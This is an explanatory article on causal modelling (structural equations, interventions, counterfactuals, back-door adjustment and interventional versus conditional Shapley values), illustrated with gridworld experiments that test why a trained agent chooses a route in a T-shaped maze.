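# Causal models for explaining what machine-learning systems do: from simulator experiments to explanations of an agent's choices

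## Causal networks, structural equations and simulated agents

A causal model is a mathematical description of how the parts of a system affect one another. Its variables stand for things that can take different values, and the model specifies which variables depend directly on which others. Researchers can use the model to work out which variables will tend to vary together and what would happen if someone changed one of them from outside. Epidemiologists use causal models to study whether a drug works, economists use them to study how schooling affects income, and AI safety researchers use them to explain why a trained machine-learning system makes the choices it does.

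The method dates from 1921, when the American geneticist Sewall Wright combined equations with diagrams of arrows to represent claims such as "the disease causes the symptom", which ordinary probability notation cannot express. The modern theory comes mostly from two books, *Causation, Prediction, and Search* by Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines, and *Causality* by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) calls them the major works in the field.

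Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020) point out in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* that knowing an AI system's architecture, training algorithm and data does not generally let anyone, even the engineers who wrote its code, predict what it will do after training. But the engineers can experiment on the system far more freely than a doctor can experiment on a patient.

### An agent in a room with lava

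Déletang and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind introduce their method with a gridworld, a simple video game played on square tiles. One tile holds a reward pill and some are lava. The player moves one tile at a time and has to pick up the pill without stepping into the lava.

The *agent* is the part of the software that chooses the moves. The *environment* is everything else: the floor, the lava, the pill and the rules that determine what each move does. At every time step, the environment passes the agent an observation, such as the tiles around it, and the agent returns an action. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions from what it has observed. Here the policy is a neural network that the researchers trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which actions that lead to reward become more probable. Training ends before the analysis begins, and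 the network's weights no longer change after that.

A *rollout* is one run of the agent in the environment, recorded step by step. The *simulator* is the software that runs the agent and environment together. An analyst can use it to reset a run, branch it or edit it partway through.

In a rollout, the lava and the pill may start on random tiles, and the policy usually gives probabilities (70% left, 30% right) rather than a single move. The computer makes these random choices using a pseudo-random number generator, which expands one starting number, the *seed*, into a long sequence of numbers that look random. The same seed always gives the same sequence, and therefore the same rollout.

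### Bayesian networks, and what makes one causal

Suppose an analyst records three yes-or-no facts about each rollout. L is whether lava lies on the direct route to the pill, D is whether the agent takes a detour, and T is whether the rollout lasts more than ten steps. The analyst draws L → D → T. There is no arrow from L to T because lava lengthens a rollout only by causing a detour. An agent that takes the direct route has a short rollout whether it reaches the pill or burns in the lava.

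A *Bayesian network* is a graph like this one, without cycles, plus a probability table for each variable given its *parents*, the variables whose arrows point directly into it. The tables have to multiply together to give the probability of every combination of values:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

The vertical bar means "given that". Take some made-up numbers. Lava lies on the direct route in 40% of rollouts. The agent takes a detour 90% of the time when it does and 20% of the time when it doesn't. Rollouts with a detour last more than ten steps 80% of the time, and rollouts without one 10% of the time. Then the probability of lava, a detour and a long run all together is

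P(L=1, D=1, T=1) = P(L=1) × P(D=1 | L=1) × P(T=1 | D=1) = 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.288.

We calculate the probabilities of the other seven combinations the same way. For example, the probability of lava, no detour and a short run, presumably one that ends in the lava, is 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.036. Because of the missing arrow, the network needs only five numbers, while a list of the eight combinations needs seven. The difference is enormous in a system with hundreds of variables.

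Nothing so far is causal. The analyst can reverse both arrows, giving T → D → L, and fill in new tables from the same data: P(T=1) = 0.436, P(D=1 | T=1) ≈ 0.881, P(L=1 | D=1) = 0.75, and so on. The product for lava, a detour and a long run is again 0.288, and the other seven combinations also match. The reversed network describes the analyst's observations exactly as well as the original, even though it puts the length of the run first and the lava last.

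The two networks make different predictions about interventions. Suppose the analyst forces the agent to take the detour in every rollout, whether or not there is lava. In the network L → D → T, this has no effect on the lava, which still lies on the direct route 40% of the time. The backwards network gives 75%, because in that network the detour is a cause of the lava.

A *causal Bayesian network* is a Bayesian network that also gives the correct distribution when an experimenter sets some of its variables from outside. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, require the same product formula to hold whichever variables are set, with new tables for those variables and the old tables for the rest. Each table then represents a mechanism, a part of the system that keeps working as before when someone changes a different part.

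Observation alone cannot supply this extra content. Pearl (2009) writes in *Causal inference in statistics* that we cannot learn from the joint distribution of symptoms and diseases whether curing the symptoms would cure the disease. Hammond, Everitt and colleagues make the same point in an introduction for the Causal Incentives Working Group, using the example of a lawn sprinkler and green grass. From the joint distribution alone, we could not know which probability table to replace when someone turns the sprinkler on.

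An arrow from X to Y therefore means that changing X makes a difference to Y when all the other variables are held fixed at some set of values. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, this "directness" is relative to the variables in the model. If the analyst dropped D from the lava example, L would become a direct cause of T. Leaving an arrow out is usually a stronger claim than including one, because it means that changing X makes no difference to Y, whatever values the other variables are held at. If the agent hesitates near lava even when it ends up going straight, for example, the graph should include L → T, and an experiment could show this.

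### Structural causal models

A probability table gives the odds of a detour without going into why the agent took one on this occasion and not on that one. *Structural causal models* replace each table with an equation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a homely example, a gas grill:

- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

With the gas connected, the knob at 3, the igniter pressed and the meat on, the flame is 3 and the meat comes out well done. To represent somebody overriding the burner and setting the flame to low (with kerosene and a match, for example), we replace the second equation with Flame = 1. The meat then comes out rare, but the knob stays at 3. As a structural equation, "Flame = Gas level × Igniter" runs only from the causes on the right to the effect on the left, whereas in algebra it could be read in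 either direction.

The grill has no randomness in it. Most systems do, and a structural causal model puts all of it into *noise terms*, inputs that the model does not explain. For the lava agent, let U_L, U_D and U_T be three independent random numbers between 0 and 1, and write:

- L = 1 if U_L is below 0.4
- D = 1 if U_D is below 0.9 (when L = 1) or below 0.2 (when L = 0)
- T = 1 if U_T is below 0.8 (when D = 1) or below 0.1 (when D = 0)

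In each case the variable is 0 otherwise. Once the three noise terms have their values, everything else follows with certainty.

Averaging over the noise turns the structural equations back into the causal Bayesian network. U_D falls below 0.9 in 90% of cases, so P(D=1 | L=1) = 0.9, as in the table. This always works when the noise terms are independent of one another. If two equations share a noise term, that term is a *confounder*, a common cause of both variables, and it needs its own node in the graph.

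Converting a causal network into structural equations does not give a unique result. For example, we could change the equation for D so that without lava the agent takes a detour when U_D is above 0.8 instead of below 0.2. The probability of a detour without lava is still 20%, every table stays the same, and no experiment that counts detours with and without lava could tell the two models apart. But suppose that in a single rollout there was no lava and the agent took the detour anyway. Under the original equation, it would certainly have taken the detour with lava too, because U_D must have been below 0.2 and therefore below 0.9. Under the altered equation, the probability that it would have done so is only 50%, because U_D was between 0.8 and 1 and only half of that range is below 0.9.

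De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, proves that each structural model with independent noise entails one causal graphical model (a slightly more general version of the causal Bayesian network). The converse is false, because different structural models can entail the same graphical model and still disagree widely about what would have happened to an individual under another treatment. The paper illustrates this with an imaginary drug trial in which Alice received a dose of 4 and scored 5 on a scale of health, somewhat below the average of 7.8 for that dose. Two structural models fit the trial results perfectly but give different scores for Alice on a dose of 6, where the average is 9.7. Her score would have been about 6.9 if patients who do worse than average on one dose also do worse on the other, and about 12.6 if the ranking flips between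 the doses.

### The network of an agent and its environment

Three variables were enough to summarise a rollout. The rollout itself also has a causal network, a much longer one, and Déletang and colleagues build it from four variables per time step:

| Variable | In the lava room | Direct causes |
|---|---|---|
| World state, wₜ | where the agent, pill and lava are | previous world state, previous action |
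| Observation, oₜ | the tiles the agent can see | present world state |
| Memory, mₜ | what the agent's network carries forward | previous memory, present observation |
| Action, aₜ | a move in one of four directions | present memory |

Drawn out, the network is a single chain that winds back and forth between environment and agent, with two sets of arrows that carry the world and the memory forward in time:

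```
w₁ → o₁ → m₁ → a₁ → w₂ → o₂ → m₂ → a₂ → w₃ → ...

w₁ → w₂ → w₃ → ...        m₁ → m₂ → m₃ → ...
```

The agent and the environment influence each other, but giving each variable a time index keeps the causal graph free of cycles, because an action changes the next world state, not the current one. Of the four mechanisms, the policy covers the one that updates the memory and the one that picks the action, and the other two belong to the environment.

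Much of this diagram's usefulness comes from the arrows it lacks. No arrow runs from the world state to the action, so the world state can affect the action only through an observation and then the memory. Lava that the agent has never observed therefore cannot be the reason it turned left. The only arrow from the agent back to the world starts at the action, but an agent with no memory of its own can use its actions to store information in the world. For example, it can walk along the left-hand wall and later use its position there as a reminder. In a recording of ordinary behaviour, this can look just like remembering.

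As a causal Bayesian network, the system has these four tables, the same ones at every step:

```
P(wₜ | wₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)     P(oₜ | wₜ)     P(mₜ | mₜ₋₁, oₜ)     P(aₜ | mₜ)
```

The probability of a whole rollout is the product of all of them, 200 factors for a run of 50 steps. To get a structural model out of it, Déletang and colleagues bring in the seed, which they write ω (omega), and replace the tables with functions:

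```
wₜ = W(wₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, ω)     oₜ = O(wₜ, ω)     mₜ = M(mₜ₋₁, oₜ, ω)     aₜ = A(mₜ, ω)
```

Suppose the policy gives "left" a probability of 0.7 at some fork. The program draws a number between 0 and 1 and sends the agent left if the number is below 0.7. With one seed, the draw is 0.31, so the agent goes left every time the analyst repeats the run. With another, the draw is 0.84 and the agent goes right. The seed determines every random draw in the run, so it plays the role of the noise terms until the analyst fixes it, after which the run is deterministic.

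Software that uses a pseudo-random number generator already works this way, so for a program this is hardly an idealisation. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) argue in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* that every standard reinforcement-learning problem implicitly encodes a structural causal model.

### Three kinds of question

Pearl sorts the questions we can ask of a causal model into three levels, often called seeing, doing and imagining. The scheme is still standard, and *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026), for example, sets out the same three levels. De Lara illustrates them using aspirin as an example.

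*Association* concerns which things occur together, such as the recovery rate among people who take aspirin. This is written P(Y | X = x), and estimating it requires only records of what happened.

*Intervention* concerns what would follow from an action, such as what share of patients would recover if we gave them aspirin. This is written P(Y | do(X = x)), where "do" marks a value that somebody sets from outside. The answer can differ from the recovery rate among patients who chose to take aspirin, because those patients may differ from the ones who didn't.

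A *counterfactual* concerns how one particular case would have turned out if something about it had been different. For example, if Alice did not take aspirin and her headache stayed, we can ask whether she would have recovered if she had taken it.

The lava agent provides an example of each. Seeing the agent take a detour raises the probability of lava on the direct route from 0.4 to 0.75. Forcing the agent to take the detour leaves it at 0.4. For the rollout with a detour and no lava, the probability that the agent would also have taken the detour had there been lava is 1 or 0.5, depending on which of the two structural models is right. Calculating the first number requires only a joint distribution, the second requires a causal Bayesian network, and the third generally requires a structural model. A higher-level model can also be used to answer lower-level questions, but a lower-level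 model generally can't be used to answer higher-level ones, as *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) notes in its summary of the scheme.

Some statisticians would rather do without the third level. Philip Dawid called counterfactuals "metaphysical" in 2000, because nobody can both give Alice the aspirin and withhold it from her on the same evening. This objection is strong in medicine but much weaker for a program in a simulator, where the analyst can restart the run with the same seed, add the lava and watch what the agent does. The rerun shows which of the two structural models is right. Dawid's objection applies again once the agent acts in the physical world, or if its owner won't let anyone rerun it.

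### What counts as an explanation

Saying "the agent went around because there was lava in the way" implies that the agent would have gone straight without the lava. This is a guess until an analyst removes the lava, leaves everything else unchanged and sees the agent go straight. An explanation in this sense is a tested claim about what would have changed the agent's choice, either in one rollout or in general (for example, removing the lava cuts detours from 90% to 20%).

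Philosophers will recognise this as an interventionist view of causation, on which a cause is, roughly, something that can be manipulated to change its effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* compares Pearl's version with a rival one by James Woodward. It also discusses the objection that all such theories are circular, since intervening on something already means causing something. This may be a problem for anyone trying to define causation without relying on causal concepts, but it doesn't prevent an analyst from finding out whether the lava mattered.

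Explanations of this sort leave out individual neurons and how the network computes its decision. Déletang and colleagues do this on purpose. They want simple statements in everyday concepts, such as "the agent prefers green over red apples", and they treat the agent as a black box, studying it through its inputs and outputs, though they add that one could also intervene on its internal state. An account of the neurons might be more complete, but it would be hard to use when deciding whether to deploy the system.

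### Agent, simulator and reasoning engine

Their set-up has three parts. The first is the trained agent coupled to an environment. In all six case studies, the environment is a gridworld, and the analyst has no information from the people who trained the agent but can compare it with other trained agents.

The second part, the simulator, stores a rollout as a list of steps, each with the seed, the internal states of the agent and environment, and the observation and action that passed between them. The analyst can rewind the list to any step, extend it, or change any entry. Changing the seed at the first step produces a whole new rollout. If the analyst instead changes the state at the second step, for instance by adding a lava tile, the result is a branch that shares its beginning with the original run and then diverges.

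The *causal reasoning engine*, the third part, is software for calculating with causal models. Its input is a small model, such as L → D → T, that the analyst builds for the question at hand, rather than the long network of world states and memories. The model's variables may be features computed from rollouts ("agent takes left path") or hypotheses about the agent ("the agent avoids lava tiles"). The analyst specifies how the variables depend on one another and sets the probabilities by hand or by counting outcomes in simulated rollouts. The engine then computes the answer to any association, intervention or counterfactual question about those variables.

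A typical study starts with informal exploration of the agent's behaviour in the simulator to find out which questions are worth asking. Researchers then build a causal model, use the engine to answer their questions, and ideally check the answers against new simulator runs. This check matters because the engine only deduces answers from the model, so it will return a precise number even if the graph is missing an arrow. Déletang and colleagues say that the hard part is thinking of the right hypotheses and experiments, which takes ingenuity and a lot of labour, and that they do not know how to automate it.

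## Why watching an agent is not enough: conditioning and intervening

Counting what happens in recorded rollouts is the easiest way to study an agent, and it is enough to answer some questions. It fails when two possible reasons for a choice always occur together. Déletang and colleagues demonstrate this with two agents that look almost identical in ordinary recordings but choose where to go for different reasons.

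### Two agents in a maze

The maze is shaped like a T. A reward pill lies at the end of the left or the right arm, and the rollout finishes when the agent reaches either end. In the ordinary version, the floor is sand whenever the pill is on the left and grass whenever it is on the right. An agent could therefore find the pill every time by looking only at the floor.

The researchers trained agent A on only these two mazes and agent B on all four combinations of floor and pill, so the floor was useless as a guide for agent B. The analyst, who doesn't know this, wants to find out whether each agent goes to the pill or follows the floor.

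The causal model has four variables. R is the location of the reward pill, F is the type of floor, T is the end of the maze that the agent reaches, and C is whatever part of the program picks the maze:

```
C → R → T
C → F → T
```

C is a confounder that the analyst does not observe. It makes the pill and the floor vary together even though neither affects the other. If the agent goes left whenever the pill is on the left, it may be responding to the pill or only to the floor.

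### The do-operator

As structural equations, the maze and the agent look like this:

- C = U_C
- R = f_R(C)
- F = f_F(C)
- T = f_T(R, F, U_T)

The *do-operator* replaces one variable's equation with a constant, as when somebody set the gas grill's flame by hand. Under do(R = left), the second equation becomes R = left and the other three stay the same. C still determines the floor but no longer affects the pill. Conditioning on R = left instead leaves all four equations alone and discards the rollouts in which the pill was on the right, so every remaining rollout has a sand floor.

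Hünermund and Bareinboim (2019), in *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics*, trace the idea of intervening to the economists Strotz and Wold, who in 1960, before the notation existed, described controlling a variable as "wiping out" its equation.

In a causal Bayesian network, the same operation deletes one factor from the product of probability tables:

P(v₁, …, vₙ | do(X = x)) = the product of P(vᵢ | parents of vᵢ) over every variable except X

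This holds for combinations of values in which X = x, and all other combinations have probability zero. The formula is called the *truncated factorisation*. Forcing the lava agent to take a detour left the probability of lava at 0.4 because the formula drops the table for the detour and keeps the table for the lava.

For the maze, the full product is

P(c, r, f, t) = P(c) × P(r | c) × P(f | c) × P(t | r, f)

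and putting the pill somewhere by hand removes P(r | c):

P(c, f, t | do(r)) = P(c) × P(f | c) × P(t | r, f)

The analyst cannot observe C, so we add up over its values. The sum of P(c) × P(f | c) over all c is just P(f), the overall frequency of each floor. Adding up over the two floors as well gives the *adjustment formula*:

P(t | do(r)) = Σ_f P(t | f, r) × **P(f)**

Ordinary conditioning gives

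P(t | r) = Σ_f P(t | f, r) × **P(f | r)**

Both formulas average the agent's behaviour over the two floors and differ only in the weights, shown in bold. Conditioning weights each floor by how often it occurs when a pill is in that position, which puts all the weight on one floor in the ordinary maze. The adjustment formula weights each floor by how often it occurs overall.

### What the experiment found

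For each rollout, the researchers picked one of the two ordinary mazes at random, put the agent at the start and then decided at random whether to move the pill to the other arm. In another experiment, they changed the floor at random instead. They estimated the probabilities from 1,000 rollouts, starting from a flat prior, so the estimate is slightly below 1 even when an outcome occurs every time.

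In the table below, the "left floor" is the floor that normally goes with a pill on the left, and the "right floor" is the other one.

| What the analyst does | What the agent does | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the pill on the left | Goes left | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Sees the pill on the right | Goes right | 0.987 | 0.996 |
| Puts the pill on the left | Goes left | 0.536 | 0.996 |
| Puts the pill on the right | Goes right | 0.473 | 0.996 |
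| Lays the left floor | Goes left | 0.996 | 0.515 |
| Lays the right floor | Goes right | 0.987 | 0.497 |

Agent B finds the pill wherever the analyst puts it, and changing the floor makes no difference. Agent A responds to the floor and hardly at all to the pill. It goes left with probability 0.536 when the analyst puts the pill on the left, and with probability 1 − 0.473 = 0.527 when the analyst puts it on the right. Moving the pill changes agent A's probability of going left by about 0.009, compared with 0.992 for agent B. From the ordinary recordings alone, the pill would appear to make a difference of 0.983 for agent A, almost as much as for agent B.

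The values 0.536 and 0.473 might look like an agent choosing at random, but agent A's choice is almost completely predictable from the floor. Suppose it ignores the pill altogether, going left 99.6% of the time on the left floor and 1.3% of the time on the right floor. If p is the share of rollouts with the left floor, then

0.996 × p + 0.013 × (1 − p) = 0.536, so p ≈ 0.53

and the figure for a pill on the right gives

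0.004 × p + 0.987 × (1 − p) = 0.473, so p ≈ 0.52.

The two estimates nearly agree, and in both the left floor came up slightly more than half the time. Chance could easily produce such an imbalance in 1,000 draws. Each floor cannot have come up in exactly half of the rollouts, because the right floor would then contribute 0.5 × 0.987 = 0.494 to the second figure. That is already more than 0.473, so the probability of going right on the left floor would have to be negative.

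The paper's floor labels are also inconsistent. According to the training description, agent A learned in mazes where the pill was on the left when the floor was sand and on the right when it was grass. But in the reported results, it goes left on grass and right on sand. Presumably the labels were swapped in one of the two places. This doesn't affect the conclusion, because agent A uses the floor to choose its direction under either labelling.

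Moving the pill shows that agent A isn't heading for it, but doesn't show what the agent is responding to. Déletang and colleagues admit that the floor was easy to spot by eye in this maze, and that a confounded feature can be much harder to find elsewhere.

### The cells that observation never fills

The right-hand side of the adjustment formula contains no do-operator, so it may seem that an analyst with enough ordinary rollouts could have calculated 0.536 without touching the maze. But the formula uses the agent's behaviour in all four combinations of pill and floor. Ordinary rollouts of agent A supply only two of them:

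| Probability of going left | Left floor | Right floor |
|---|---|---|
| Pill on the left | 0.996 | never occurs |
| Pill on the right | never occurs | 0.013 |

To calculate P(T = left | do(R = left)), the analyst needs both cells in the top row but has only one. Conditioning avoids this problem because it gives the missing cell a weight of zero.

Statisticians call the missing requirement *positivity*. Labrecque (2026), in *How do causal assumptions work?*, writes it as 0 < P(A = 1 | L = l) < 1, which means that at every level l of the confounders, some cases receive the treatment A and some don't. Labrecque's example is an imaginary prenatal programme. Newborn mortality is 2.3 per 1,000 in hospitals that use the programme and 2.6 in hospitals that don't, so the programme appears to save lives. But in large specialist ("tertiary") hospitals, mortality is 2.3 with or without the programme.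 In the other hospitals, mortality is 2.9 and none use the programme, so Labrecque's table has "NA" in the cells for those hospitals with the programme.

A regression on these data would give an effect of zero, estimated entirely from the tertiary hospitals, with no sign of the gap. The analyst might then conclude that the programme does nothing anywhere. An analyst of agent A who fitted a curve through the two available cells would run the same risk.

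Reweighting does not help either. *Inverse probability weighting*, a common alternative to the adjustment formula, weights each case by the inverse of its treatment's probability given the confounders, so rare combinations count for more. In the ordinary maze, the pill's position is certain once we know the floor, so every recorded rollout gets a weight of 1 and the data stay unchanged. The data contain no rollouts with a mismatched pill and floor that could be given more weight.

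Labrecque distinguishes combinations that cannot occur from combinations that happen to be missing from a small sample. A larger sample can supply the second kind. In the maze, the program rules out the mismatched combinations, so a million ordinary rollouts would leave the same two cells empty. But the analyst can fill them by moving the pill.

Hünermund and Bareinboim explain that a causal quantity is *identifiable* from observation if any two models with the same graph and the same observational distribution must agree on it. Agents A and B fit the same graph and produce the same ordinary rollouts, apart from a difference of about one percentage point on the right-hand side. Yet P(T = left | do(R = left)) is 0.536 for one and 0.996 for the other, so no calculation from the ordinary rollouts could have given both answers.

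### When observation is enough

A small change to the maze would have made observation sufficient. Suppose the two floors are equally common and the program mismatches the pill and the floor in one rollout out of ten. The pill and the floor still mostly go together, so agent A still looks like a pill-seeker. With the pill on the left, it goes left with probability

0.9 × 0.996 + 0.1 × 0.013 ≈ 0.90.

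But now all four cells contain data, and the adjustment formula gives

0.5 × 0.996 + 0.5 × 0.013 ≈ 0.50.

The analyst gets the right answer without intervening, just by recording the floor and using the right weights.

Pearl's *back-door criterion* determines which variables an analyst has to record for this to work. The analyst first deletes every arrow that leaves the cause. Any path that still connects the cause to the effect is a back-door path, and the recorded variables have to block all such paths. In the maze, the only back-door path is R ← C → F → T. Holding F fixed blocks it, so the analyst does not need to observe C. But the criterion depends only on the graph, so the original maze satisfies it too, and the analyst has to check positivity separately.

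Adjusting for every recorded variable can bias an estimate. In Hünermund and Bareinboim's example, a college degree affects earnings partly through a person's occupation, and unmeasured factors affect both occupation and earnings. This makes occupation a *collider*, a variable with two arrows pointing into it. People with and without degrees who hold the same job are likely to differ in those unmeasured factors, so comparing them creates a correlation between degree and earnings that isn't causal. In this example, the economist should adjust for socio-economic background, which affects both the chance of getting a degree and later earnings, but not for occupation.

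Observation is also enough when the analyst records all the direct causes of the variable in question. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) derives this as a lemma from the truncated factorisation. Once we hold an action's parents fixed, the action's own probability table contributes only a constant, which cancels, so observing the action gives the same result as forcing it. In the network from the previous section, the action's only parent is the agent's memory. An analyst who records the memory can therefore learn from ordinary rollouts what a step to the left does to the world, as long as the policy sometimes steps left with that memory.

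Observation can be enough even when the confounder is hidden and no recorded variable blocks its path. The *front-door criterion* applies when the whole effect passes through a mediator that the analyst can measure and that the hidden confounder doesn't directly affect. Hünermund and Bareinboim give the example of an education policy that improves graduates' job prospects only by raising their test scores. The analyst estimates the policy's effect on scores and the scores' effect on job prospects, then combines the two estimates.

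Both criteria are special cases of Pearl's *do-calculus*, which consists of three rules for rewriting expressions. Under conditions that the analyst checks on the graph, the rules make it possible to:

1. add or drop an observation,
2. exchange an intervention for an observation,
3. add or drop an intervention.

Deriving the adjustment formula for the maze takes two steps. The second rule gives P(t | do(r), f) = P(t | r, f), because no back-door path remains open once we know the floor. The third gives P(f | do(r)) = P(f), because moving the pill does not change the floor. Substituting both into the sum over f gives the formula.

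*Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* (2012) proves that the three rules suffice for the classical problem. If they cannot turn a causal effect into an expression made of observational probabilities, no other method can do so from the graph and the data alone. Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash (2026), in *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability*, confirm this but show that it does not extend to arbitrary combinations of datasets. They construct a graph with four observed variables, X, Z, W and T, and assume three datasets, one on X and Z, one on X and T, and one on Z and W. These datasets determine how W and T vary together, but no sequence of do-calculus steps can derive it. So when an analyst has several partial logs, a question may be answerable even if the do-calculus fails to answer it. The completeness proofs also assume positivity, so they would not have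 helped with the original maze.

Randomising a variable makes most of this unnecessary. When the researchers moved the pill in half of the rollouts, the pill was on the left half the time for both left and right floors. The floor then carried no information about the pill, so P(f | r) = P(f). The two formulas become the same, and counting how often the agent goes left when the pill is on the left gives the effect of putting it there.

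Randomisation achieves what Labrecque calls *exchangeability*, meaning that the rollouts with the pill on the left are, on average, like the others in every respect except the pill's position. It therefore deals with confounders that nobody has thought of, which adjustment can't do. Randomisation also fills the empty cells. Randomising the pill's position would have shown that agent A ignores the pill, even if the analyst had never noticed the floor.

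### The same choice in feature attribution

A similar disagreement arises in *feature attribution*, a family of methods that divide the credit for a model's output among its inputs. Many of these methods use *Shapley values*, which game theorists use to split a payoff fairly among players. Here the players are the input features, and the payoff is the difference between the model's output in one case and its average output. The analyst reveals the features one at a time, notes how much each one changes the expected output, and averages these changes over all possible orders.

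It is hard to decide what output to expect when only some of the features are known. *Conditional* Shapley values average the output over cases in which the known features have the given values. *Interventional* (or marginal) Shapley values set the known features to those values and draw the others from their usual distribution, regardless of the known ones. This is again the choice between P(f | r) and P(f). Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two methods give the same expected output only when the features are independent.

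Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, made the causal argument for the interventional version, using a model with two inputs. Both inputs are 0 or 1 with equal probability, they always have the same value, and the model simply outputs the first one: f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. This is an idealised agent A. Let x₁ = 1 stand for the left floor, x₂ = 1 for a pill on the left, and an output of 1 for going left. Suppose that both inputs are 1. The expected outputs are:

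| What is known | Conditional | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Floor only | 1 | 1 |
| Pill only | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In the conditional column, revealing the pill before the floor raises the expected output from 1/2 to 1, because a pill on the left always means a left floor. Revealing it after the floor adds nothing. The pill therefore gets the average, (1/2 + 0) / 2 = 1/4, and by symmetry the floor also gets 1/4. In the interventional column, the pill adds nothing in either order, so it gets 0 and the floor gets the full 1/2. Conditional Shapley values give half the credit to an input that the model never uses.

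Janzing and colleagues argue that we should distinguish features of the real world from the numbers fed into the model. The model's inputs cause its output, and an analyst can set each one independently, however the pill and the floor are related in the world. The paper's formula for the effect of setting an input is the adjustment formula with the remaining inputs in place of the floor. Janzing and colleagues also point out that the inventors of SHAP, the best-known software for Shapley values, defined the conditional version but used the interventional one as an approximation because it was easier to compute. They think the approximation was right and that other researchers' attempts to improve it made it worse.

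They support this with experiments on linear models, in which interventional values come closer to each feature's true contribution. But their measure of the true contribution, the feature's coefficient times its distance from the mean, is exactly the interventional Shapley value of a linear model. The experiments therefore show how much the two versions can differ, but not which one an analyst should want.

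Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between conditioning and intervening depends on the purpose of the explanation. They trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from four features, leaving out body mass index. Conditional Shapley values still gave credit to body mass index, because it correlates with features such as waist circumference. This is wrong as a description of the model, but it could alert an auditor that a model depends indirectly on a characteristic its designers deliberately excluded.

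Chen and colleagues then compared the two versions on two tasks. The first was to change the output of a model of loan defaults. They set each applicant's highest-ranked features to their average values, and the interventional ranking reduced the predicted risk much more than the conditional one. The second was to learn about biology from a model of a simulated drug response that depended on 40 genes out of 1,000. The model had picked somewhat arbitrarily among correlated genes, and the conditional ranking found more of the 40.

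Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, calls the conditional version fundamentally unsound because it treats correlation as causation. For a linear model that uses only its second input, with coefficient β₂, the conditional version gives the unused first input a value of (ρ/2) × β₂ × x₁, where ρ is the correlation between the two standardised inputs. This is 0.4 when ρ = 0.8 and β₂ = x₁ = 1. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, replies that the two versions measure different quantities and that the choice is "not a settled matter". Conditional values are relevant for someone who wants to know which features carry information about the prediction. Recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used version of the software for decision trees, use the interventional version by default.

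*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third option that accounts for how the features affect one another in the world. A feature that influences another also gets credit for its indirect effect on the output. In the maze, the pill and the floor only share a common cause, so changing one does not change the other, and the causal Shapley values are the same as the interventional ones.

The main objection to interventional values is that they require the model's output for combinations of inputs that may be impossible. Rozenfeld's example is a person under 16 with a driving licence. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) prefers conditional values, arguing that a policy's response to an undefined state has no clear interpretation.

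This is the positivity problem in another form, except that a model, unlike a set of recordings, will produce an output for any input. That output is informative only for some inputs. A maze with a sand floor and a pill on the right is unusual but possible, and the analyst wanted to know how agent A behaves in it. If the observation shows two copies of the agent in a game that only ever has one, the policy will still choose an action, but that action is weak evidence of how it behaves in the game.

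## Choosing the variables and drawing the graph

In the T-shaped maze, the pill and the floor were obvious choices of variable. Usually the analyst has to work out which variables to use before running any experiment, and a different choice can lead to a different explanation. After a road accident, a traffic engineer might blame the road design and a sociologist might blame the pub near the highway. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) use this example in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* to argue that the choice of variables is partly subjective. Once the variables are chosen, however, the equations between them are objectively correct or incorrect, and experiments can check them.

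### Variables that can be set separately

Suppose Martha says "hello" loudly. If she had not said "hello", she could not have said it loudly, but saying "hello" didn't cause her to say it loudly. The dependence comes from the meaning of the words. Halpern and Hitchcock therefore require variables to be *logically independent*, so that no value of one rules out a value of another by definition. Otherwise some interventions make no sense, such as making Martha both say nothing and say "hello" loudly.

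An analyst of the maze could easily break this rule by adding a variable S for whether the agent ends up at the pill. The pill's location R and the agent's final position T already determine S, so nobody can change S while holding R and T fixed. An arrow from T to S would look like a very strong causal effect, but it would only restate the definition of S. It is better to leave S out of the graph and calculate it afterwards.

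The values of a single variable, by contrast, should exclude one another, and there should be enough of them to distinguish cases with different effects. Halpern and Hitchcock imagine a stuck front door that opens only after a solid push. Two values, "solid push" and "no solid push", are enough to explain whether the door opens. If any push at all also sets off an alarm, the variable needs a third value for a gentle push. Similarly, a variable that records only whether there is lava on the direct route may be enough to explain an agent's detours, but not if the agent also slows down whenever it sees lava elsewhere in the room.

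### Interventions that mean more than one thing

Even when the variables are logically independent, setting one of them can be ambiguous. Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, explain this with an imaginary study of cholesterol and heart disease. Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, HDL, which protects against heart disease, and LDL, which causes it:

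| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Share of people | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 48% | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 12% | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 32% | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 8% | 0.3 |

Among people with medium cholesterol, the risk is (0.12 × 0.1 + 0.32 × 0.8) / 0.44 ≈ 0.61. But if a doctor set everyone's cholesterol to medium, the risk would depend on how the doctor did it. A drug that does so by raising HDL and lowering LDL gives a risk of 0.1, while one that does so by lowering HDL and raising LDL gives a risk of 0.8.

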